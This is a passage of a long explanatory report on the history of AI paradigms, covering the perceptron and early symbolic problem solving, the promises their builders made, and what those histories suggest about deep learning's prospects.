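# What earlier approaches to AI promised and delivered, and what that says about deep learning

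## The question and how each case is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make computers do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Since the mid-1950s, researchers have tried several quite different approaches, most of which began with public promises that their builders did not keep. Today's chatbots and most other current AI use deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Observers disagree about whether the earlier disappointments help predict deep learning's future.

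Some expect deep learning to follow the pattern of earlier approaches to AI. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compares large language models, the networks that produce a chatbot's text, with the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems ended up as a feature of databases and other ordinary business software. Senator thinks, and hopes, that language models will go the same way: the excitement will fade slowly and developers will gain one more tool. Mitchell (2021) reviewed the field's booms and busts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* and judged that the cycle would probably continue. Jerry Kaplan, who cofounded the expert-systems company Teknowledge, said "It's different just like last time" at a public discussion reported in Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025).

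Others think the old failures have little bearing on deep learning. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) traces the failure of expert systems to the need to state a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. People know more than they can put into words, so the rules captured only the shallowest part. Language models absorb knowledge from text without anyone spelling it out, so on this argument they don't face the same obstacle. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), reasons instead from AI's current progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and from signs that AI already speeds up AI research. Patel now expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

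The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Senator does not rule out that larger versions of current models will reach human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Forecasters who take the possibility seriously still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

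*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) sets out the argument that because people have repeatedly oversold AI, today's projections are probably too optimistic too. To test it, Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. The promises varied more than their reputation suggests, which affects what we can conclude from them.

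### The paradigms and the terms

In this report, a paradigm is a family of AI methods that share one idea of how a machine becomes competent. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) takes the word from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it to mean the theories and methods that a research community accepts as its guide.

The perceptron, which the US Navy presented to the press in 1958, was a simple neural network that learned to sort inputs into classes by adjusting numerical weights. Symbolic problem solving, from the same years, used programs that searched through chains of logical steps according to rules written by people. Expert systems applied that idea to a single specialism, such as diagnosing blood infections, using rules that engineers gathered by interviewing specialists. The large symbolic projects of the 1980s were Japan's Fifth Generation project,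 a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Cyc, an American attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form that a logic program could use. Statistical speech recognition and machine translation replaced hand-written rules of language with probabilities estimated from large collections of recordings and texts. Bayesian networks represent a problem as a graph of uncertain facts and calculate how evidence about one fact changes the probability of the others. Deep learning trains many layers of artificial neurons to find which features of an image, a sound or a text matter, so that people don't have to specify them.

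The seven cases are related. Three are symbolic AI, the manipulation of explicit symbols by rules of logic or search, and the perceptron is a distant ancestor of deep learning. The statistical methods broke more sharply with earlier work. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s drew nothing from statistics or probability.

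In this report, a *stated goal* is what a paradigm's builders or sponsors said it would achieve, including any date they gave for achieving it, in a source that a reader can trace. This requirement excludes some of the best-known quotations. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and people still repeat the line as proof of the field's early folly. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it and that the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

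A *durable use* is a practical application that still works, or that ordinary software has absorbed, ten years or more after it began. Absorption has to count because otherwise a method would be judged a failure once it became so common that people stopped noticing it.

*Scaling* means improving a system by adding computing power, data or size while keeping the basic method. A *plateau* is a lasting period in which more effort or scale brings little progress towards the stated goal, so a method can be on a plateau for one goal while still improving towards another. The *bottleneck* is the resource or step that limited a paradigm. For expert systems, it was the slow work of getting rules out of specialists.

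An *AI winter* is a period of sharply reduced funding for AI and interest in it. The phrase came from inside the field. At a 1984 conference panel, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big government programmes collapse, every startup fails and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts the panel and concludes that the worst case had come true by the end of the decade. Attendance at the field's main American conference fell by about three quarters, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. On finishing a doctorate in 1990, Mitchell was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of job applications.

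It is less clear whether there was also a winter in the 1970s. Mitchell and Senator both count one and link it to the Lighthill report of 1973, a British government review that was harsh about the field's prospects. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* disputes this with membership figures for the ACM's AI group, which grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and the column acknowledges that the few elite laboratories that depended on American military grants may well have suffered. Cuts at a few leading laboratories in a growing field fit the definition of a winter poorly, unlike the slump of the late 1980s.

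A winter is a loss of funding, which is also different from a plateau in a method's progress. Funding can fall while a method is still improving, or grow after it has stalled. During the retreat of the late 1980s, work on speech recognition at DARPA, the US military research agency, progressed well while the agency's other AI projects disappointed.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each paradigm:

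1. What did its builders or sponsors promise, and by when?
2. What were people using ten years later?
3. What stopped further progress?
4. Did anyone reach the goal later, and by which method?

The second question includes a ten-year wait because early reports of success are a poor guide to whether a system will last. Dhar lists expert systems that did well in engineering, accounting, tax planning and mineral prospecting, while Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes twentieth-century AI as "rarely applied outside lab". These can both be fair if many systems worked when their builders wrote about them but few stayed in use. Deep learning's breakthrough in computer vision came in 2012, so its early uses in image recognition are old enough to judge. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so no use of it can pass the ten-year test before late 2032, however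 many people rely on it now.

The disagreement over deep learning is mostly about what stopped the earlier paradigms. In Dhar's account, each paradigm overcame the obstacle that had held back the one before. Expert systems needed people to supply the rules. Machine-learning programs learned rules from data, but people still had to choose which features of the data to feed them, which was also laborious. Deep learning removed much of that labour too. Optimists can read this as a list of obstacles overcome, while sceptics can point out that every method so far has brought a new obstacle that its enthusiasts did not foresee. The history fits both readings, and the argument that language models escape the bottleneck of expert systems does not settle the disagreement, because it shows only that one limit is gone.

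Technical limits also never fully explain a slump. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that the dominant paradigms before each slump had bottlenecks that can be stated mathematically. A single-layer perceptron, for instance, can separate two classes of input only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, divides them. But the paper treats such limits as necessary for the slumps, not sufficient, and accepts that overpromising and inadequate hardware may also have contributed. Some of the companies of the 1980s sold specialised AI workstations and failed because cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them, not because of problems with reasoning or knowledge.

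Asking about later success lets us assign credit and blame correctly. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took thirty-nine. The winning techniques had little relevance to other tasks, so the victory did not bring the general understanding of thought that early researchers had hoped to gain from chess.

### Levels of goal, and missed dates

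Programmes usually have more than one goal, and the verdict on a programme depends on which goal it is judged by. A hypothetical case shows how much the verdicts can differ.

Suppose that in 1985 a railway, a ministry and a university begin joint work on planning software. The railway wants a program by 1988 that can draw up its freight timetable in a day instead of a week. The ministry, which pays most of the bill, wants a single planner by 1990 that will work for any transport network. The professor in charge tells a newspaper that the same methods will lead to human-level AI by 2000. The railway gets its program in 1989, and its staff are still using a descendant of it in 2005. The ministry's planner handles two networks, fails on the third and loses its funding in 1991. In 2010 an unrelated company sells a general planner that works by a different method. No human-level AI exists by 2000,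 and the project's methods never produce one.

| Level of goal | Target | Date | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Freight timetable in a day, by 1988 | Missed by a year | Reached by the programme's own method, with durable use |
| Sponsor | Planner for any network, by 1990 | Missed | Reached in 2010 by another method |
| Human-level AI | Nearly all human intellectual work, by 2000 | Missed | Not reached by this method |

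A historian who quotes the professor will call the programme a failure. The railway's dispatchers would be puzzled to hear it.

The same confusion arises with real programmes. Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of 1956 to 1973 was largely about human-level AI, while that of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow programs that companies could sell. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three published individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Listing the expert-systems boom as a second failed attempt at human-level AI is therefore misleading, because few of the people building those systems had promised that. Sponsors' aims can be equally hard to establish. Mitchell describes DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 as funding for progress towards general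 AI, whereas *How the AI Boom Went Bust* stresses that the initiative's backers promoted it to Congress for its direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

The verdict on deep learning also depends on how ambitious a goal it is judged against. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* acknowledges that neural networks beat expectations "in one application after another" in the 2010s, but harshly criticizes claims that chatbots are on their way to AGI. These judgments are compatible because only the second is about human-level AI, while the first is about products.

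Every row of the invented table has a missed date, but the goals had three different outcomes, so dates and goals need separate scores. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the fate of 914 AI companies, shows the same need in real promises. It draws on a database of 239 public AI predictions and promises with a target year, the oldest from 1958. Thirteen came true on time, five came true late, 17 came true in part and 89 remain unmet. The other 115 are presumably not yet due, so about a tenth of the 124 that have come due were met on time. For the unmet promises, the median time elapsed is already 3.7 times what the promisers allowed.

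Elon Musk alone made 78 of the promises in the sample, and 95 concern self-driving vehicles, so the one-tenth figure reflects a few vocal people more than it reflects AI paradigms. Some of the 89 unmet promises will come true late and others never will, and a missed deadline doesn't show which. Predictions elsewhere in computing often came true late. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* points out that people made overoptimistic predictions about graphics, databases and computer-based communication in the same years as the early AI forecasts, and that the fields eventually met and surpassed those predictions.

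## The perceptron, 1957–1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to explain how brains learn to recognise things. The perceptron was his theory of how they might do it, to be tested by building a machine based on it. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, supported the work from July 1957.

### What Rosenblatt and the Navy promised

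In July 1958 Rosenblatt and Marshall Yovits of ONR presented the project to reporters in Washington. They had no machine yet, so they simulated one on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer. The program learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of a field and got 97 of 100 trials right.

The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its "embryo" of a computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The wording is the reporter's and is not attributed to a named speaker. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) also quotes a second Times report, which attributes narrower predictions to Rosenblatt. In that report, he expected later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names, and considered printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands within reach. He thought translating speech from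 one language to another would take one more, difficult step.

Rosenblatt's own article that summer, in the laboratory's magazine, covered much of the same material. He wrote that the perceptron could "in principle" read print and script and respond to verbal commands (Rosenblatt, 1958). He placed a speech translator one stage later, perhaps with a conventional computer to handle grammar. The machine might also prepare abstracts for researchers and, in a more distant future, help to fly and land aircraft or describe new environments for space explorers. Rosenblatt called all this speculation that nobody could yet evaluate, and he ruled out practical applications in the immediate future. The next stage might take "two years or ten years". He gave a firm date only for a working model, which was due within a year.

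So reporters did not invent the large claims, though the article does not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness. Rosenblatt was sometimes bolder than the article's caveats suggest. In 1959 he wrote of a machine "capable of having original ideas". But when asked what the perceptron could not do, he answered "Love", "Hope" and "Despair", in an exchange that punctum books has reprinted. He later complained that the press had handled the announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but Yovits told Olazaran that ONR had welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs public support.

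### How a perceptron learns

A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. Learning consists of changing the weights. In the 1958 design, units simply grew stronger with use. The rule that made the perceptron famous dates from 1960 and changes the weights only after a mistake:

change in weight = step size × (wanted output − actual output) × input

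The unit outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it stays silent. If it stays silent when it should fire, the learning rule raises the weights on its active inputs and lowers its threshold, so that it fires more easily. If it fires when it should stay silent, the rule does the reverse.

Suppose a unit has two light sensors and should fire when at least one of them is lit. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, and the step size is 1. A trainer shows the four possible inputs in the same order on each pass: neither sensor lit, right only, left only, both. The unit makes five mistakes:

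| Pass | Sensors lit | Sum | Threshold | Unit | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0 | 0 | Fires wrongly | Threshold rises to 1 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 1 | Wrongly silent | Right weight rises to 1, threshold falls to 0 |
| 2 | Neither | 0 | 0 | Fires wrongly | Threshold rises to 1 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 1 | Wrongly silent | Left weight rises to 1, threshold falls to 0 |
| 3 | Neither | 0 | 0 | Fires wrongly | Threshold rises to 1 |

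Both weights and the threshold are now 1, and the unit gets all four inputs right. It learned the rule "at least one" solely from corrections made after its errors, and sometimes the same error needed correcting more than once.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem states that if some setting of the weights solves the problem, the procedure will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. It doesn't apply when no such setting exists. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, at first didn't believe the theorem but later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for having guessed it.

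### The Mark I and its tests

The promised working model was the Mark I, which filled a room. Its operators' manual is dated February 1960, so the machine was at most several months late. A camera projected an image onto a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Each of 512 association units took signals from up to 40 sensors through largely random wiring, which stayed fixed during learning. Each association unit had one adjustable weight on its link to the eight outputs, and a small motor set that weight by turning a variable resistor.

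The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the machine as an experimental tool for studying a limited class of perceptrons. To erase what it had learned, the operator turned a switch, waited about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, then turned the switch again and waited about as long.

Albert Murray, an engineer at the same laboratory, tested whether such a machine might help interpret aerial photographs. He trained it to respond to one target shape, then counted how often it found the target and how often it responded to something else (Murray, 1961, *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*).

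| Target | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes and patterns | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| The same cross, with four looks at each image and some training on non-targets | 6 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Ship against a cluttered background | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a protective earth bank | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

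In the first test the machine found every X, but it also responded to every E and every O. It did much better when it was given extra looks and trained on what to ignore. The pictures of ships and aircraft were filled-in silhouettes, traced from photographs and always the same way up, which makes the results on them less impressive. The grid was so coarse, with no shades of grey, that a real photograph became "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". There were also few trials. They show that the machine could learn simple shapes from examples, which was new in 1960, but it was still a very long way from recognising people.

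The coarse grid was part of the trouble, and so was the design. A perceptron treated two images as similar if they lit many of the same sensors. A square on the left and an identical square on the right might light none of the same sensors, so training the machine on one would not help it recognise the other. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) and listed fifteen unsolved problems. The hardest included separating a figure from its background, on which Rosenblatt reported almost no progress.

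Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes mid-1960s film of a researcher teaching the machine to tell men from women. When it classed George Harrison, who had long hair, as a woman, the researcher pressed the switch marked "wrong".

### What one layer cannot do

Suppose the unit with two sensors should now fire when exactly one of them is lit. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must meet four conditions:

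- With neither sensor lit it stays silent, so 0 < *t*.
- With only the left lit it fires, so *a* ≥ *t*.
- With only the right lit it fires, so *b* ≥ *t*.
- With both lit it stays silent, so *a* + *b* < *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is greater than *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

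Adding one "hidden" unit between the sensors and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both sensors are lit. Each sensor's direct link to the output has a weight of 1, the hidden unit's link has a weight of −2, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. When one sensor is lit, the sum is 1 and the output fires. When both are lit, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output does not fire.

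Researchers knew all this by 1961. In a review that year, which Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer. Hawkins noted that more layers would remove those limits, but that nobody had a general way to train the intermediate layers.

A perceptron like the Mark I can solve the exclusive-or problem if one of its fixed association units is connected to both sensors. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert therefore went further and asked how many sensors an association unit would need as problems grew. To decide whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, at least one unit must be connected to the entire grid. To decide whether a figure is in one piece, the number of sensors required grows without limit as the grid does. On a grid of 100 by 100, some units would each have to be connected to many hundreds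 of sensors. That defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small, local observations. Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary computer programs handle both tasks easily.

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weak defence of a machine that was supposed to be useful. Block argued more convincingly that Rosenblatt's group had treated the single layer as "a temporary handhold", whereas the critics took it for "the final structure".

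Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general.

### Did the book end the work?

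In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". The dates make this claim hard to accept without qualification. Besides Rosenblatt's, Olazaran identifies two main American neural-network projects, one under Bernard Widrow at Stanford University and one under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute. Both had turned to other work by about 1966, before the book appeared.

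Their members gave Olazaran much the same reason. With a single layer, the unit that gave the wrong answer is also the one whose weights need changing. With hidden units, the trainer knows what the output should have been but not what each hidden unit should have done, so it is unclear which weights to change. Widrow's group could train a first layer if the second stayed fixed, but could not train both. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Nils Nilsson, of Rosen's group, could not solve the problem either. With its money running out, the group hired one of Minsky's students and built a robot controlled by symbolic programs, then the rising approach to AI.

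Minsky's influence began well before the book. He had argued against Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, published a critique in 1961 and consulted for Rosen's institute. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort from going into what they considered misleading attempts at applications.

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a sailing accident in 1971, but he had lost most of his funding. Marvin Denicoff of ONR told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants "well before" the book came out. ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could offer millions but preferred symbolic AI. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed the loss of that money on the Mansfield Amendment, which required research in the 1970 defence budget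 to have direct military relevance. Denicoff and the colleague disagreed about the amounts, but neither gave the book as the main cause.

More money might not have helped. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. The 512 motor-driven weights filled a room, so many thousands were not feasible. Widrow's group had much smaller electrochemical weights, about a centimetre long, but still got stuck on training.

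Olazaran, a sociologist, concludes that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies, and that nothing in their case was compelling in itself. This persuasively describes how readers came to apply theorems about one layer to all neural networks, but Olazaran gives too little weight to his own interviews, in which one technical obstacle comes up repeatedly. One weakness of the interviews is that they date from around 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and their early supporters had reason to remember being unlucky rather than wrong. But Hawkins and Rosenblatt had described the same obstacle in print in 1961 and 1962.

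The main obstacle was the lack of a way to train multilayer networks, and limited funding and hardware made it worse. *Perceptrons* probably mainly discouraged people who had not yet entered the field. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks by the 1980s.

### What people used, and when

Ten years after the Washington press event, nobody was using perceptrons to read, listen or translate, but telephone equipment was already using a similar unit, the Adaline. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published its learning rule in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt and a few months after him. The name was short for "adaptive linear neuron", and they changed the last word to "element" when neurons went out of fashion.

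Rosenblatt's rule adjusts the weights using only whether the unit fired, while Widrow and Hoff's uses the weighted sum before the threshold, so the correction depends on how far that sum is from the target. If the target is 1, the sum is 0.4, the step size is 0.5 and the input is 1, the weight rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.3.

Without its threshold, a trainable artificial neuron is an adaptive filter, which takes a weighted sum of recent samples of a signal and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the error. From about 1965, Robert Lucky's team at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct the distortion that each telephone line adds to data. Widrow said this let modems send four times as much data over the same line without losing reliability. Bell Laboratories also built an echo canceller for long-distance and satellite calls, in which a filter learns to predict the echo and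 the equipment subtracts it. By the time of Olazaran's interviews, according to Widrow, even the cheapest modems contained an adaptive filter. This lasting use took only about five years to arrive, but it belongs to neural-network research in general more than to Rosenblatt, and it had nothing to do with seeing or thinking.

Researchers took much longer to learn how to train several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on backpropagation, which extends Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden units. Backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small, calculable change in the error. After the network computes its output, the method works backwards from the error, layer by layer, assigning each hidden unit a share of the error that depends on its weights to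 the units it feeds into. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen had lacked this method. The article appeared 24 years after Rosenblatt listed the problem and 17 years after Minsky and Papert guessed that such networks would lead nowhere.

Backpropagation had its first prominent success at Bell Laboratories, where researchers worked from the mid-1980s on reading handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service. According to Communications of the ACM, NCR built the resulting system, whose creators included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, into its commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Rosenblatt had written 38 years earlier that a perceptron could in principle read script, but this system read only numbers. Machines now routinely read handwriting.

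Other promises of 1958 had to wait for the much larger networks of the years after 2012.

| Promise | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read print and handwriting | Rosenblatt | Met by neural networks, starting with digits |
| Respond to spoken commands | Rosenblatt | Met first by statistical methods, later by neural networks |
| Recognise people and name them | Rosenblatt, as reported in the Times | Met by neural networks |
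| Translate speech into another language | Rosenblatt | Met by neural networks |
| Prepare abstracts of documents | Rosenblatt | Met by neural networks |
| Land aircraft automatically | Rosenblatt | Met by conventional control systems |
| Reproduce itself and be conscious | The Times, on the Navy's expectations | No self-reproducing machine; no agreed test for consciousness |

Rosenblatt's predictions have proved much more accurate than their reputation suggests, partly because he gave dates for hardly any of them. The perceptron itself fulfilled none of them. A bigger Mark I would not have fulfilled them either, because on problems like those Minsky and Papert studied, a larger input grid made the single-layer design's difficulties worse. Greater scale became useful only once researchers could train the layers between input and output.

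## General problem solving by search and logic, 1955–1973

Researchers who wanted to program intelligence directly received most of the money that Rosenblatt could not attract. They treated thinking as a search through possible steps, guided by rules, and hoped that one set of methods would solve every kind of problem. This earliest form of symbolic AI dominated the field until the early 1970s.

### What the founders promised

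The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe any part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. For the summer, they promised only "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, and they set no date for a thinking machine. They thought the main obstacle was that no one knew how to write programs that made full use of existing computers.

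Herbert Simon and Allen Newell came to Dartmouth in 1956 with a program that already ran. They had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic, with Clifford Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. In November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh what they expected next. The speech, published as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, contains four predictions for the following ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints:

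- A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology will "take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs.

Simon also predicted, without giving a date, that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". His list included a program that could tell the letter A from the letter O, one that played checkers fairly well, and a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer.

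In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies, Simon made his most quoted claim, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to predict that people would keep many kinds of work. Simon expected them to keep jobs that involved rough ground, face-to-face service or loosely defined problems. He based this on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even if machines can do everything, it is most efficient to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well.

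But this context softens only the forecast about jobs. Comparative advantage determines who does a task when both a person and a machine could do it, so it does not weaken the claim that machines could do the work. Communications of the ACM quotes another 1960 passage, in which Simon put machines that could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" much less than 25 years away. That amounts to a promise of human-level AI by 1985, and nobody had built it by then.

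The most notorious and least reliable forecast of the period is the "three to eight years" that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky, who denied saying it. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, added that other researchers thought this wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years". The article begins with an eyewitness account of Shakey, the robot that Charles Rosen's group built after giving up on neural networks. Darrach describes it rolling down a corridor, finding a block and pushing it off a platform. Bertram Raphael, one of the robot's builders, later said that Darrach had seen no demonstration, because the laboratory was changing computers throughout the visit. Darrach also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months, but according to one historian, it could barely manage a straight corridor.

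Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Minsky may also have said something of the kind without meaning it. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before an interview in 1993, one of Minsky's former associates warned him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times. It is fairer to judge Minsky by a book he published in 1967. He wrote in it that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but it had not been by the 1990s.

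Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said, correctly, more than 50. The survey came after several disappointments, so it probably understates the optimism of ten years earlier. But even in 1961 Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job.

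### How the General Problem Solver worked

Simon, Newell and Shaw followed the Logic Theorist with a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). It was general in that they kept its problem-solving method separate from the facts about any one problem. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a user had to supply a starting state, a goal and operators, which are actions that change one state into another. The program also needed a way to detect differences between states and a table showing which operators might reduce which differences.

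GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out an important difference and looked up an operator that might reduce it. If it couldn't use that operator, it made removing the obstacle a new goal and applied the same method to it.

Goldwater's *Cognitive Modeling* uses the Tower of Hanoi to teach the method. Three disks are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

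The most important difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. It cannot move because the other two are on top of it, so the new goal is to get both of them to the middle peg. The medium disk cannot go there while the small disk is on top of it, so the next goal is to move the small disk out of the way. Nothing prevents that, and the program can begin:

| Move | Disk | To peg | Reason |
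|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Right | Frees the medium disk |
| 2 | Medium | Middle | Uncovers the large disk |
| 3 | Small | Middle | Clears the right peg |
| 4 | Large | Right | Removes the main difference |
| 5 | Small | Left | Frees the medium disk |
| 6 | Medium | Right | Removes the next difference |
| 7 | Small | Right | Completes the tower |

The starting position allows more than a thousand legal sequences of seven moves, and only this one solves the puzzle. Means-ends analysis finds it without trying the others.

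It does so partly because someone has already specified that the large disk matters most. People also had to decide how to describe the problem, which could take most of the effort. Saul Amarel studied the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He restated it five times, and each version was easier to solve than the last. A program given the final version had much less left to work out than a person given the original story. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell focused increasingly on finding and overcoming the inflexibilities that kept GPS and its relatives from becoming a general theory of the mind, and he was still working on this when he died in 1992.

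### The combinatorial explosion

The Tower of Hanoi offers at most three legal moves at a time, and with three disks it has only 27 possible positions. Most problems that people care about are far larger. Suppose that a problem offers ten choices at every step and that a computer can check a million sequences a second, which was well beyond the machines of the 1960s. The number of sequences is 10 multiplied by itself once for each step:

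| Steps | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | A tenth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |
| 20 | 100 million trillion | 3.2 million years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time. Ruling out bad choices helps much more. If a rule of thumb, or heuristic, cuts the choices at each step from ten to five, searching fifteen steps takes eight and a half hours instead of 32 years.

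McCarthy and colleagues had pointed out in 1955 that trying every possible answer in order was inefficient, and GPS was built to use heuristics instead. But the founders of AI underestimated how hard it would be to find heuristics that worked for more than one kind of problem. Heuristics that save time in chess are useless in geometry. Researchers could make a program efficient by giving it detailed knowledge of one subject, but then it was no longer a general problem solver.

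In the early 1970s mathematicians explained the difficulty more precisely by identifying a large family of problems, called NP-complete, for which every known method could take explosively long in the worst case. AI researchers then found such problems in almost every area they studied, including planning, learning and reasoning. This dashed hopes that a single ingenious method would work for all of them, though progress was still possible because many practical cases are much easier than the worst one.

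Danny Hillis, who later founded a supercomputer company, saw the mood change at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When he visited its AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, general intelligence seemed like it might be close. A few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", and the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

### What Dreyfus and Lighthill got right

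The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued as early as 1965 that simple demonstrations were misleading. RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess Newell and Simon's research. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that their programs could solve certain types of problem but gave no evidence of insight into intelligence.

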